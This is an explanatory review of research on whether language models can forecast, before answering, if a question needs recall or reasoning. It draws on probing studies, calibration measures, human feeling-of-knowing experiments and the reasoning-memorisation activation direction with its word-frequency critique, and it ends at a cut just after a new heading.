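# Can language models tell, before answering, whether a question needs recall or reasoning?

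## What counts as recall, as reasoning and as a prediction made in advance

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question by recall, reproducing a fact it met in training from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or by reasoning, which means calculating, comparing or inferring, often in a written chain of steps. It would be useful for a model to tell beforehand which of these a question needs, because a missing fact has to be looked up with a search engine or obtained from someone who knows it, while a hard derivation needs more time to reason. Psychologists have long asked the same question about people, who often sense that they know a name before they can produce it.

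A model can't work out the birth year of a minor politician, so it has to remember it. Hardly anyone remembers that 47 × 83 is 3,901, but people can calculate it. The product 12 × 12 looks like the same kind of question, yet most people who went through school remember that it is 144. Finding the age at which Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize takes both recall and reasoning, because one has to remember that she was born in 1867 and won in 1903, then subtract.

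Most questions are more like the Curie question than the politician one. Even 47 × 83 takes both recall and reasoning. Long multiplication splits it into 47 × 3 = 141 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, which *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) calls partial products, and adds them. To get 141, a model needs 7 × 3 and 4 × 3, and *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) points out that it must rely on the single-digit tables for these. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes those tables as a compact cache of results that repeated addition would also give. So one model may recall what another computes, and the wording of the question doesn't determine which.

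### Where recall stops and reasoning starts

Recall here means producing an answer stored in the weights, with little or no transformation. Reasoning means deriving an answer through intermediate steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* and treat it as a matter of degree.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer division. Its working definition of memorisation is the near-exact retrieval of a token sequence seen before, which tends to fail when the wording changes. Its example is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot deduce it. Comprehension is looser and relies on learned associations that survive a paraphrase. Asked where Sammy might go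 if he wants to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because it associates the phrases, without a chain of inference.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning, the remaining category, as search. The solver starts from the input *x* and moves through states, *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁) and so on, until a stopping condition holds. However many steps this takes, both the choice of the next step and the moment of stopping have to depend on what the solver has found so far. This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of reasoning, under which multiplying two two-digit numbers by a fixed procedure would count; here it would be a borderline case at best. The everyday sense is more useful for sorting questions by what would help a model answer them, because a model that struggles with 47 × 83 needs working space whether or not the working counts as search. Recall,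 as used here, includes memorisation and most of comprehension.

Whether a question needs recall or reasoning can also depend on how many similar questions the model has seen. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school word problems of a certain kind and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may need to reason through a fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st by little more than habit. If the training text included the test question itself, memorisation is enough to answer it.

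Evidence from inside a model suggests that arithmetic doesn't always belong with reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked components of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, by how widely they are shared across the training data, and removed those that matter only to scattered examples. The edited model could recite only 3 to 16% of the passages it had memorised. It kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 74 to 86% on factual questions with no source text provided, and 66 to 74% on mathematics heavy in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a model of this size memorises sums or relies on narrow machinery for exact calculation,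 but either possibility is a problem for a scheme that classes all arithmetic as reasoning.

Recall also occurs within written reasoning. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school word problems and on versions with rarer numbers or formats. Accuracy fell from 82.0% on the original problems to 25.6% on the altered ones. Some of that drop surely reflects difficulty, since the altered set included longer numbers, decimals and base-2 arithmetic. When asked to capitalise book titles, the model got 87.5% right answering directly but only 26.7% reasoning step by step. Reasoning at length by default can therefore lower accuracy when a model is unsure whether a question needs recall or reasoning.

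### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

Question type is the label "recall" or "reasoning" given to a question, and it doesn't depend on which model answers. A success forecast is an estimate, made before the model answers, of how likely a given model is to get a given question right. The route is the process a model actually uses to reach its answer.

The question 12 × 12 is of the reasoning type because it is a multiplication, but a mid-sized model's route to the answer is very probably recall, and a sensible success forecast is close to 1. If the numbers are 47 × 83 and the model isn't allowed written working, the type is still reasoning, but the route almost certainly changes and the forecast should drop. A predictor that had learned only to spot multiplication signs would get the type right for both questions, but it would be useless for predicting the route or the chance of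 success.

Conversely, a model can recognise instantly that the question about the politician's birth year is factual without being able to tell whether it has stored the answer. Reading comprehension is enough to recognise the type, but predicting success takes information about what the model has stored. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) stresses this difference between question-side and model-side information. It criticises an earlier test of self-knowledge that asked models to pick out unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label there is the same for models of any size and for humans, so the test can't measure what a model knows about itself.

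A system that provides help needs both the forecast, to decide whether to help, and the type, to decide what kind of help to give.

### Where the correct labels come from

To test a prediction, researchers need to know the truth it aims at, and each target gets its truth in a different way.

For question type the cheap method is to label whole datasets. Seven recur in this field:

- **PopQA**: factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
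- **TriviaQA**: general-knowledge questions of the pub-quiz sort.
- **SimpleQA**: short factual questions from OpenAI, each with a single checkable answer, chosen to be hard for models.
- **GSM8K**: school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- **MATH**: problems from school mathematics competitions.
- **MMLU-Pro**: multiple-choice questions with up to ten options across academic and professional subjects.
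- **GPQA**: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to resist a quick web search.

Researchers usually classify the first three as tests of recall, and GSM8K and MATH as tests of reasoning. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are harder to classify. When Merullo and colleagues removed the memorisation components, accuracy on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on its computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

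The alternative is to have an AI judge label each question separately. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *KLEAR* for 7,340 Korean multiple-choice questions. Their judge, GPT-5.4, graded the knowledge each question requires and, on a separate scale, how much work it takes to apply that knowledge. At the bottom of the application scale, the recalled fact is the answer; at the top, the solver must decide between competing rules that could govern the case. The judge put 61.1% of the questions at the bottom. The share was 50.6% even in the set built from professional licensing exams, so a single label for that whole set would be wrong for about half of its questions.

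The judge has its own weaknesses. On 60 questions that two people also labelled, its agreement with them on whether a question required application was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other at only 0.60, which suggests the boundary is unclear. The judge was also given the correct answer and a worked solution, and without the solution its agreement dropped to 0.47. Even a correct label doesn't show why a model fails. Among wrong answers to questions that required application, Kim and colleagues traced 40.5 to 44.8% to missing or mistaken knowledge, and about as many to misapplying knowledge.

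Grading answers doesn't always show whether a model knows them, partly because answer keys can be incomplete. Seo and colleagues mention a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, especially on yes-or-no questions. A single graded answer also doesn't show how reliably the model knows it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) therefore draws 20 separate responses to each question and measures the share that match the key, which gives a 21-level score instead of a right-or-wrong grade.

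The route to an answer, recall or reasoning, is the hardest of the three to pin down, because either process can produce the same correct answer. The usual approach is a perturbation test, which alters the question and checks how the model's answer changes. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a translated set of 250 GSM8K-style problems. They kept the problems that a model could solve within ten tries without writing any reasoning, since it may have memorised those. Then they changed one number so that the correct answer changed too. A model that had memorised the problem should still give the old answer. In a separate test, they reworded the problem but kept the numbers, which should cause a model that relies on the exact wording to make errors.

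| Altered problems in English | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a number change, no written reasoning | 31% | 27% | 32% |
| Old answer after a number change, with written reasoning | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| Correct after rewording, no written reasoning | 70% | 86% | 81% |
| Correct after rewording, with written reasoning | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but mostly recompute. Their figures for how often models gave the old answer are upper bounds, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The rewording figures probably exaggerate memorisation too, because a model that solved a problem once in ten tries may fail on a rerun even without rewording.

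How much memorisation such tests find depends heavily on the material. *GeoLaux* (2025) reports that models almost never gave the original answer on 159 geometry problems with altered numbers. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic, models gave the standard answer more often than chance would explain. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers alter a problem's mathematical constraints as well as its answer, so a model may fail the altered version because it is harder.

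Changing 12 × 12 to 12 × 11 can expose a model that memorised only the first product, but a model that has memorised the whole multiplication table will recall 132 and still answer correctly. Another approach is to examine the training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) counts how often 23 appears near 18, or near their product, 414. This requires access to the training data, and a frequent pairing shows only that the model had the chance to memorise it.

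### What "before answering" means

A prediction is prospective if it uses only what is available before the model starts writing its answer or any reasoning that leads to it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) contrasts a prospective question, whether the model can answer without a supporting paragraph, with a counterfactual one, put to a model that has already answered correctly, about whether it could have done so without the paragraph. Seo and colleagues give a reason to use prospective judgements in studies of self-knowledge, which is that a model judging an answer it has already written can rely partly on reading that answer.

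Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their probability of success before and after answering. The later estimates were better in nearly every setting, most of all in mathematics, where working through a problem reveals difficulties that the question alone doesn't show.

A model processes the whole question before it writes anything, and it may do a good deal of computation at that stage. The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested got around a fifth of English, French and Chinese problems right on the first attempt with no written steps, though this ability nearly disappeared on competition problems. So for an easy question, a forecast made before writing may draw on an answer that already exists inside the model, which would make it closer to a report than a prediction.

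Researchers disagree about how much a model has worked out before it starts writing, even for tiny problems. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines two-step sums in Qwen2.5-7B, where the model must find *b* to get *a*. When the model could write its steps, there was no evidence that *b* existed beforehand. When it had to answer at once, it had to form *b* silently or find a shortcut. The same model can evidently solve the same sum in different ways, depending on whether it has room to write.

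### Scoring a forecast

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose a model scores five questions before answering them. It gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three it then gets right, and 0.7 and 0.3 to the two it gets wrong. Pairing each right answer (a positive case) with each wrong one (a negative case) makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in four of them, because 0.9 is higher than both 0.7 and 0.3, while 0.6 and 0.4 are higher only than 0.3. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

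AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70%. Halving all five scores above leaves the AUROC at 0.67, since the order doesn't change, but lowers the average confidence from 0.58 to 0.29 while the model is still right 60% of the time. A forecaster that answers "0.6" to everything has an average confidence that matches this accuracy exactly, but it can't discriminate, so its AUROC is 0.5. Expected calibration error, the common measure of miscalibration, groups forecasts of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

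Forecasts only need to rank questions well if they are used to send the least promising tenth to a person. If a model declines to answer below a fixed confidence, its stated confidence must match how often it is right. Stated forecasts don't rank questions especially well. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together, Kale found that forecasts made before answering had an AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic.

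### Probes, and what they have to beat

Asking the model is one way to get a forecast. Another is to look inside. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations; in Llama-3-8B, a widely studied open model, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers mostly take the list at the last token of the question, where the model has read everything and written nothing. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from those numbers. The standard linear form is

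*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* on questions with known labels, and the test uses questions held back from training. Geometrically, **w** is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a question lies along it.

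Probes often do better than the model's own statements. Kale compared the best probe with the model's stated forecast across five open models, taking both before the model answered. On factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.18 lower and its AUROC was 0.11 higher. On mathematics, its calibration error was only 0.01 lower and its AUROC was 0.05 higher.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it or that the information is about the model. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, and interventions can mislead. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a cruder version of the experiment, which failed to remove digits copied from the question, shifted the written value of *b* in 30% of pairs and would have led to the wrong conclusion.

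Surface baselines, which use only the words or length of the text, address the other doubt. If one does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting nothing deeper than vocabulary. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a baseline built on word frequencies and text lengths reached an AUROC of only 0.564 at predicting whether a model would change its answer, so the probes there were detecting something more.

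Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, without access to Llama's activations. The classifier used the output of a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too few to hold much knowledge. Across six datasets it reached AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.83, it seems largely by learning which subjects and question formats Llama tends to get right. On one of the datasets, ParaRel, it scored 0.83, while a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that no subject appeared in both training and test, the classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead roughly doubled even though its own score dropped.

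## People choosing whether to retrieve or calculate

The small classifier that Seo and colleagues trained could often predict Llama's success without access to what Llama had stored. People may predict their own success in a similar way. Someone who sees 23 × 27 and immediately feels that they know the product may have partly retrieved the answer, or may only find the problem familiar. Psychologists call this impression a feeling of knowing, which is how strongly a person believes they can retrieve something from memory. Most early studies measured it after a failed attempt to remember, as with a name on the tip of the tongue. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, measured it before the attempt.

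### 850 milliseconds to choose

Each participant saw an arithmetic problem with two two-digit numbers and had 850 milliseconds to choose "retrieve" or "calculate", in effect recall or reasoning. After choosing "retrieve", they had 1.4 seconds to start giving the answer, too little time to work it out on paper. After choosing "calculate", they had 20 seconds.

Correct, on-time retrievals earned far more than correct calculations, because otherwise the safe policy would be to calculate every time. In a later version of the task, described in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), people earned 50 points for a correct retrieval and 5 for a correct calculation if they both chose and answered on time. They earned 1 point if they answered correctly but missed one deadline, and nothing if they answered wrong. A thousand points were worth a dollar.

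Reder and Ritter's first experiment mixed multiplication with addition, and many participants always chose "retrieve" for the additions, then quickly calculated the answers. The second experiment therefore replaced addition with an invented operation called sharp (#). To find 24 # 16, one adds the tens digits (3), adds the units digits (10), multiplies the two sums (30), triples the result, and keeps the last two digits, which gives 90. Eighteen problems, half of them multiplications, recurred over 200 trials. Participants knew none of the answers at first and gradually learned some.

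They chose well, with a d′ of 2.04. This standard measure of how well a yes-or-no choice separates two kinds of case is 0 for guessing. If the underlying signal is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of case, this score corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. It probably overstates people's ability a little. Schunn and colleagues, whose participants did about as well, counted "calculate" as the right choice whenever the answer then took more than 1.4 seconds or was wrong. Someone who has started working on paper will take that long even if they could have retrieved the answer, so choosing to calculate would still be counted as right.

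Among the repeated problems, Reder and Ritter scattered a few that paired familiar numbers with the other operation. Someone who had seen 23 × 27 many times may well have learned its answer, but had never seen 23 # 27, which is 20. People chose "retrieve" for these switched problems just as often as for the problems they had practised. If the feeling of knowing came from a quick look at the answer, they should have chosen to calculate. How often the two numbers had appeared together best predicted their choice.

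### Making a problem familiar without its answer

This result has another possible explanation. A participant who sees 23 # 27 might mistake it for 23 × 27, briefly recall the answer to that problem and choose "retrieve" because of that. The feeling would then still depend on an answer, but to a different problem from the one shown.

Schunn and colleagues ruled out the possibility that people were glimpsing the answer before they chose, by using problems that people saw often but seldom answered. On average, in five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose, leaving no chance to work out or study the answer. These problems made up 63 of the 252 trials and were randomly mixed with ordinary ones. If people were glimpsing answers, they should have been slow to start choosing "retrieve" for these problems, because they had rarely seen the answers.

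Instead, the choice depended on exposure. Seeing a problem made people more confident that they could retrieve its answer, but no better at retrieving it. Schunn and colleagues measured exposure as the total time each participant had spent choosing, answering and studying each problem. At equal exposure, the 20 participants in the analysis chose "retrieve" about equally often for rarely answered and ordinary problems, but they knew the answer to only 9.6% of the rarely answered ones, against 25.9% of the ordinary ones. The number of times they had made the choice for a problem helped to predict whether they would choose "retrieve" again, but not how fast they answered, which depended on how often they had tried to solve it.

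A second experiment tested whether the effect lasts overnight. Participants practised one set of problems, returned 24 hours later to learn another, and saw problems from both sets with the operation switched. As before, switching the operation made no difference to the choice for problems learned that day, although people knew only 3.1% of the switched answers. The evidence is weaker for problems from the day before. People chose "retrieve" slightly more often for the pairs they had practised most, but the difference was not statistically significant across all 25 participants. It was close to significant (*p* < 0.06) after Schunn and colleagues excluded seven people who chose to retrieve either almost never or very readily.

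Each participant's own choices on the first day gave a much stronger result. How often someone had chosen "retrieve" for a problem predicted their choice on its switched version the next day, but how often they had actually retrieved its answer did not. Some of that link may come from habit, since a person who readily chooses "retrieve" one day is likely to do so the next.

### How familiarity could produce the choice

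A feeling of knowing seems pointless if forming it takes as much work as retrieving the answer. Schunn and colleagues resolve this with a computer model, SAC (source of activation confusion), in which the feeling arises partway along the path to the answer. The model is a network with a node for each number, operation and problem. Activation here is a quantity that spreads through this network, unlike a language model's activations. For each problem, the simulation runs as follows:

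1. Every problem node has a resting strength, *B* = 5 × Σ *t*ᵢ^(−0.175), where *t*ᵢ is the number of trials since the problem's *i*th appearance. A problem that appeared one trial ago and ten trials ago has a strength of 5 × (1 + 0.67), or about 8.3. Each appearance counts for less as time passes, quickly at first and then slowly.
2. When a problem appears, the nodes for its two numbers and its operation each receive 50 units of activation.
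3. Each of these nodes divides its activation among the problems linked to it, in proportion to the strength of the links. A node with links of strength 1, 2 and 3 sends out a sixth, a third and a half.
4. Each problem node adds what it receives to its resting strength. The highest total, *A*, sets the probability of choosing "retrieve", *P* = *N*[(*A* − *T*)/45], where *T* is the participant's personal threshold and *N* is the area under the normal curve to the left of the value in brackets. With a threshold of 130, a total of 130 gives a probability of 0.5, and 175 gives 0.84.
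5. If the choice is to retrieve, activation travels on from the problem node to the answer.

After the trial, the network strengthens the links it has just used, weakens the others and lets the temporary activation fade.

The third step explains why switching the operation fools people. In Schunn and colleagues' first experiment, each number belonged to two problems and each operation to eight. If all links are equally strong, each number sends 25 units to a problem that contains it, while the operation sends only about 6. A practised problem therefore receives 56 units when it appears, and 50 when its two numbers appear with the other operation. The new problem has no node of its own yet, so the choice between retrieving and calculating depends on the old problem's node.

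SAC explained 85% of the variance in individual participants' choices in Reder and Ritter's second experiment. Much of this fit comes from the personal thresholds, which capture large differences in how readily people choose "retrieve". When Schunn and colleagues shuffled each person's predictions across trials, which removed most information except their threshold, the model still explained 54%. A simpler model, in which each person chooses "retrieve" increasingly often as the session goes on, explained 71%, but it can't explain why familiar numbers matter. With its other settings unchanged, SAC explained 69% of the variance in the experiment with rarely answered problems.

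### When the signal appears in the brain

Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Participants again had 850 milliseconds to choose, then 2 seconds to type a retrieved answer or 25 seconds to calculate one. They chose about as well as Reder and Ritter's participants, with a d′ of 2.17.

For problems that people had seen 11 to 20 times, the recordings differed between trials where people retrieved the answer correctly and trials where they chose to calculate. The difference appeared about 200 milliseconds after the problem was shown, mostly over the front of the head, and again between 300 and 550 milliseconds. Both responses also grew as problems became more familiar. In participants who never retrieved a correct answer in time, the early response did not rise consistently with familiarity.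 Paynter and colleagues suggest that the early response reflects how easily a person takes in the problem, and that the later one reflects the activation of a stored memory of it, much like the problem node in SAC.

The signal's early timing is consistent with a judgement made before retrieval, but a correlation can't show that the signal causes the choice. When people chose "retrieve" and then failed, Paynter and colleagues found no significant difference in brain signals from "calculate" trials of similar familiarity. They conclude that the brain signals predicted successful retrieval better than people's own choices did. That would be surprising if the signal reflected familiarity alone, but the evidence is weak. The failed retrievals averaged fewer than five per person and came from moderately familiar problems, while the successful ones came from highly familiar problems. The lack of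 a significant difference could therefore be due to lower familiarity or too few trials.

### The rival account

The psychologist Asher Koriat argues in *How Do We Know That We Know* (1993) that people can't judge whether they know something until they try to remember it. In his accessibility account, trying to remember brings up fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or a vague association, and the feeling of knowing depends on how many come to mind and how easily. People can't tell directly which fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too. Reder's cue-familiarity account instead ties the feeling to how familiar the question itself seems.

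In one of Koriat's experiments, people studied nonsense strings of letters, recalled what they could and then judged whether they would recognise the whole string. Their confidence rose with the number of letters they recalled, whether or not the letters were correct. That number predicted recognition about as well as their judgements did (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55). On this account, the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, and it is usually accurate because most of that material is correct. It should therefore fail on questions that bring mostly wrong material to mind, and Koriat (1995) found that on such questions a stronger feeling went with worse recognition. When he asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in, none gave the right answer (Connecticut), but 42% named another state, and many of those who gave no answer still had a strong feeling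 that they knew it.

One way to decide between the accounts is to strengthen memory for the question and for the answer separately. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) did this with word pairs in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. Rating the cue words for pleasantness beforehand raised people's feeling of knowing but not their recall, while producing the answer words themselves, instead of reading them, raised recall but not the feeling. But in another experiment, with general-knowledge questions, earlier exposure to either the question or the answer strengthened the feeling.

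The word-pair results count against the idea that people detect the correct answer in memory, but they are less of a problem for Koriat, whose account doesn't require the fragments to be correct. A familiar cue may bring more of them to mind. Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, therefore point to Schunn and colleagues' rarely answered problems as the better test. People had little chance to store any answer to these problems, right or wrong, so on Koriat's account they should have chosen "retrieve" less often than for ordinary problems they had seen equally often, but they didn't. This is good evidence about choices made in under a second, but it doesn't explain what people feel after searching their memory for longer.

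Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that both accounts are right at different moments, with familiarity acting first and prompting a search whose results then shape the feeling of knowing. They base this on experiments that varied the familiarity of general-knowledge questions separately from the amount of partial information the questions tend to bring to mind. Both raised the feeling of knowing, but partial information mattered mostly when the question was familiar. That pattern appeared again when people judged after a delay, but not when they judged immediately. Spehn and Reder agree that familiarity comes first but object to the idea that it only prompts a search, because they think it already determines whether a person will retrieve or calculate.

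### Testing other predictors for the same weakness

The same manipulation can test any forecast of success, whether it comes from a person, a probe or a language model's statement. The tester makes the question more familiar without supplying the answer, then checks whether the forecast rises while accuracy stays the same. For a language model, the tester could ask for an obscure detail about a very famous person, since models have internal features that respond to familiar names. The tester could also put numbers from a well-known sum into a different calculation.

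The tester also has to confirm that the added familiarity hasn't taught the answer, as Schunn and colleagues did by checking how many of the switched problems people could solve. A high average score can't replace the test with switched problems. People can usually answer familiar questions, so a forecast based only on familiarity can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on the switched ones, as it did for Reder and Ritter's participants.

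## The activation direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions

The best-known probe for reasoning questions is a single direction in activation space. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found it in four families of open models and concluded that it controls the balance between reasoning and recall. But a probe for reasoning questions could respond to digits and mathematical words instead of the work a question requires. People made a similar mistake when they saw familiar numbers in a new problem and often chose to retrieve an answer they had never learned.

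### From two sets of questions to one direction

To find the direction, Hong and colleagues sorted questions into a reasoning set and a recall set. They split MMLU-Pro between the two by having OpenAI's GPT-4o score each question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. Questions that scored above 0.5 went into the reasoning set. That set also included all of GSM8K and MGSM, which contains GSM8K problems in ten other languages. The recall set also included all of PopQA and the humanities questions from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

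The instructions given to GPT-4o based the scores on a question's surface features as well as on what it takes to answer it. A question gained 0.5 if it contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each step of calculation, and it lost 0.4 if its answer appeared word for word in science textbooks. Inference about the humanities was scored 0, the same as factual recall. One example in the instructions gave a legal question a score of 0.35, although the accompanying explanation described it as needing several steps of reasoning.

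With the two sets in hand, the direction takes one subtraction:

**r** = (1/*n*) Σ **h**(*x*) − (1/*m*) Σ **h**(*y*)

Here *x* runs over the *n* reasoning questions, *y* runs over the *m* recall questions, and **h** is the list of activations at a question's last token in a given layer. Each layer has its own **r**. A new question's score is the projection of its activations onto **r**, which is **h** · **r** divided by the length of **r**.

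Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for reasoning questions and (1, 1) for recall questions. Then **r** is (3, 4), which has length 5. The reasoning average scores 6.4 and the recall average scores 1.4. A new question at (5, 5) scores 7 and looks like a reasoning question, while one at (2, 1) scores 2 and looks like a recall question.

Reasoning and recall questions formed separate clusters in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Reasoning questions mostly had positive scores and recall questions mostly had negative ones, especially in the middle layers. In every family except OLMo, the layer-by-layer pattern was nearly the same before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction forms during the model's initial training on text.

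The scores also seemed to form a scale. On MMLU-Pro, their rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores was 0.840 for Llama and 0.752 for Mistral, where 1 would mean the questions were in the same order. Programming tasks from MBPP and HumanEval fell near the boundary between the clusters. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that programming needs both recall and reasoning. But programming tasks also differ from both trivia and school mathematics, so a direction that tracked only subject matter could place them in the middle too.

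### Pushing a model along the direction

To test whether the models use the direction, Hong and colleagues changed the activations of every token in the question, in one layer:

**h**′ = **h** + *α***r**

A positive *α* moves the activations towards the average for reasoning questions, and a negative *α* moves them towards the average for recall questions. With *α* = 0.05, they move a twentieth of the distance between the two averages. The experiments used positive values for the reasoning datasets and negative values for the recall datasets. The strength was tuned in steps of 0.05 on validation questions, and accuracy was then measured on separate test questions.

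| Accuracy before → after (%) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, recall part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
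| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two. The gains averaged nearly 8 points on each part of MMLU-Pro and 1 to 3 points on the other datasets.

These results depend on knowing each question's type in advance, because the label determined which way to push. A system that had to work out the type for itself could use each question's score on the direction to push it further towards the side it was already on, but this would make things worse for any question on the wrong side. Hong and colleagues collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions whose position on the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score and which Llama had answered wrongly. Pushing them towards the side indicated by GPT-4o's score raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy started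 at 0, so it couldn't fall, and picking at random from the nine other options would be right about 11% of the time.

Tuning the strength on validation questions is legitimate because the test questions were separate, but it means the table shows the push at its most helpful, with little chance of showing harm. A fair comparison would tune pushes along random directions the same way and measure how much they help.

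Another experiment is more persuasive because it tested both positive and negative pushes on the same questions. The questions came from GSM8K, the recall part of MMLU-Pro, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Positive pushes improved accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems, while negative pushes improved it on the recall questions. Negative pushes also hurt accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a slight negative push even improved it. Hong and colleagues suspect that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that the models partly recalled its solutions.

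So the direction probably affects how the models answer, and the effect depends on whether it is added or subtracted. It is less clear what the direction represents. Steering that made a model treat every question more like a mathematics problem could produce much the same results as steering that made it reason.

### Word frequencies do almost as well

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, to test how much of the separation simpler cues could explain. Comparing MATH problems with PopQA questions was nearly useless. Competition problems are so much longer than questions about obscure people and places that question length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994.

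Pairing questions of almost equal length left only 20, so Nabi added more datasets and matched the overall spread of lengths instead. The final set had 200 reasoning questions from MATH and GSM8K and 200 recall questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question length | 64.8% | 0.664 |
| Word frequencies | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Difference-of-means direction, best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
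| Probe on all 1,024 activations, best layer | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| The same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.482 |

Matching made length much less useful for telling the two types of question apart, but the type could still be predicted from the words. The word-frequency classifier, which had no access to the model, got only 16 of the 400 questions wrong, and the direction got one wrong. Because the classifier left so little room for improvement, these questions can hardly show whether the activations contain any information beyond vocabulary.

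The scores at different layers also suggest that the direction reflects wording. In the first of the model's 28 layers, the direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992, almost exactly the score from word frequencies. A model has done little processing by then, so the early score probably comes from the words themselves. The AUROC reached 1.000 by layer 18, but this small increase could come from a slightly better reading of the same wording.

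Nabi argues that the separation is essentially one-dimensional, because a single direction did as well as a probe with access to all the activations. A harder task would give stronger evidence, because a richer probe can't do better when almost everything separates the questions perfectly. The best direction also isn't unique. Around layer 15, the difference of means and the probe's learned direction both separated the questions almost perfectly, although their cosine was only about 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

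### Whether the direction survives further training

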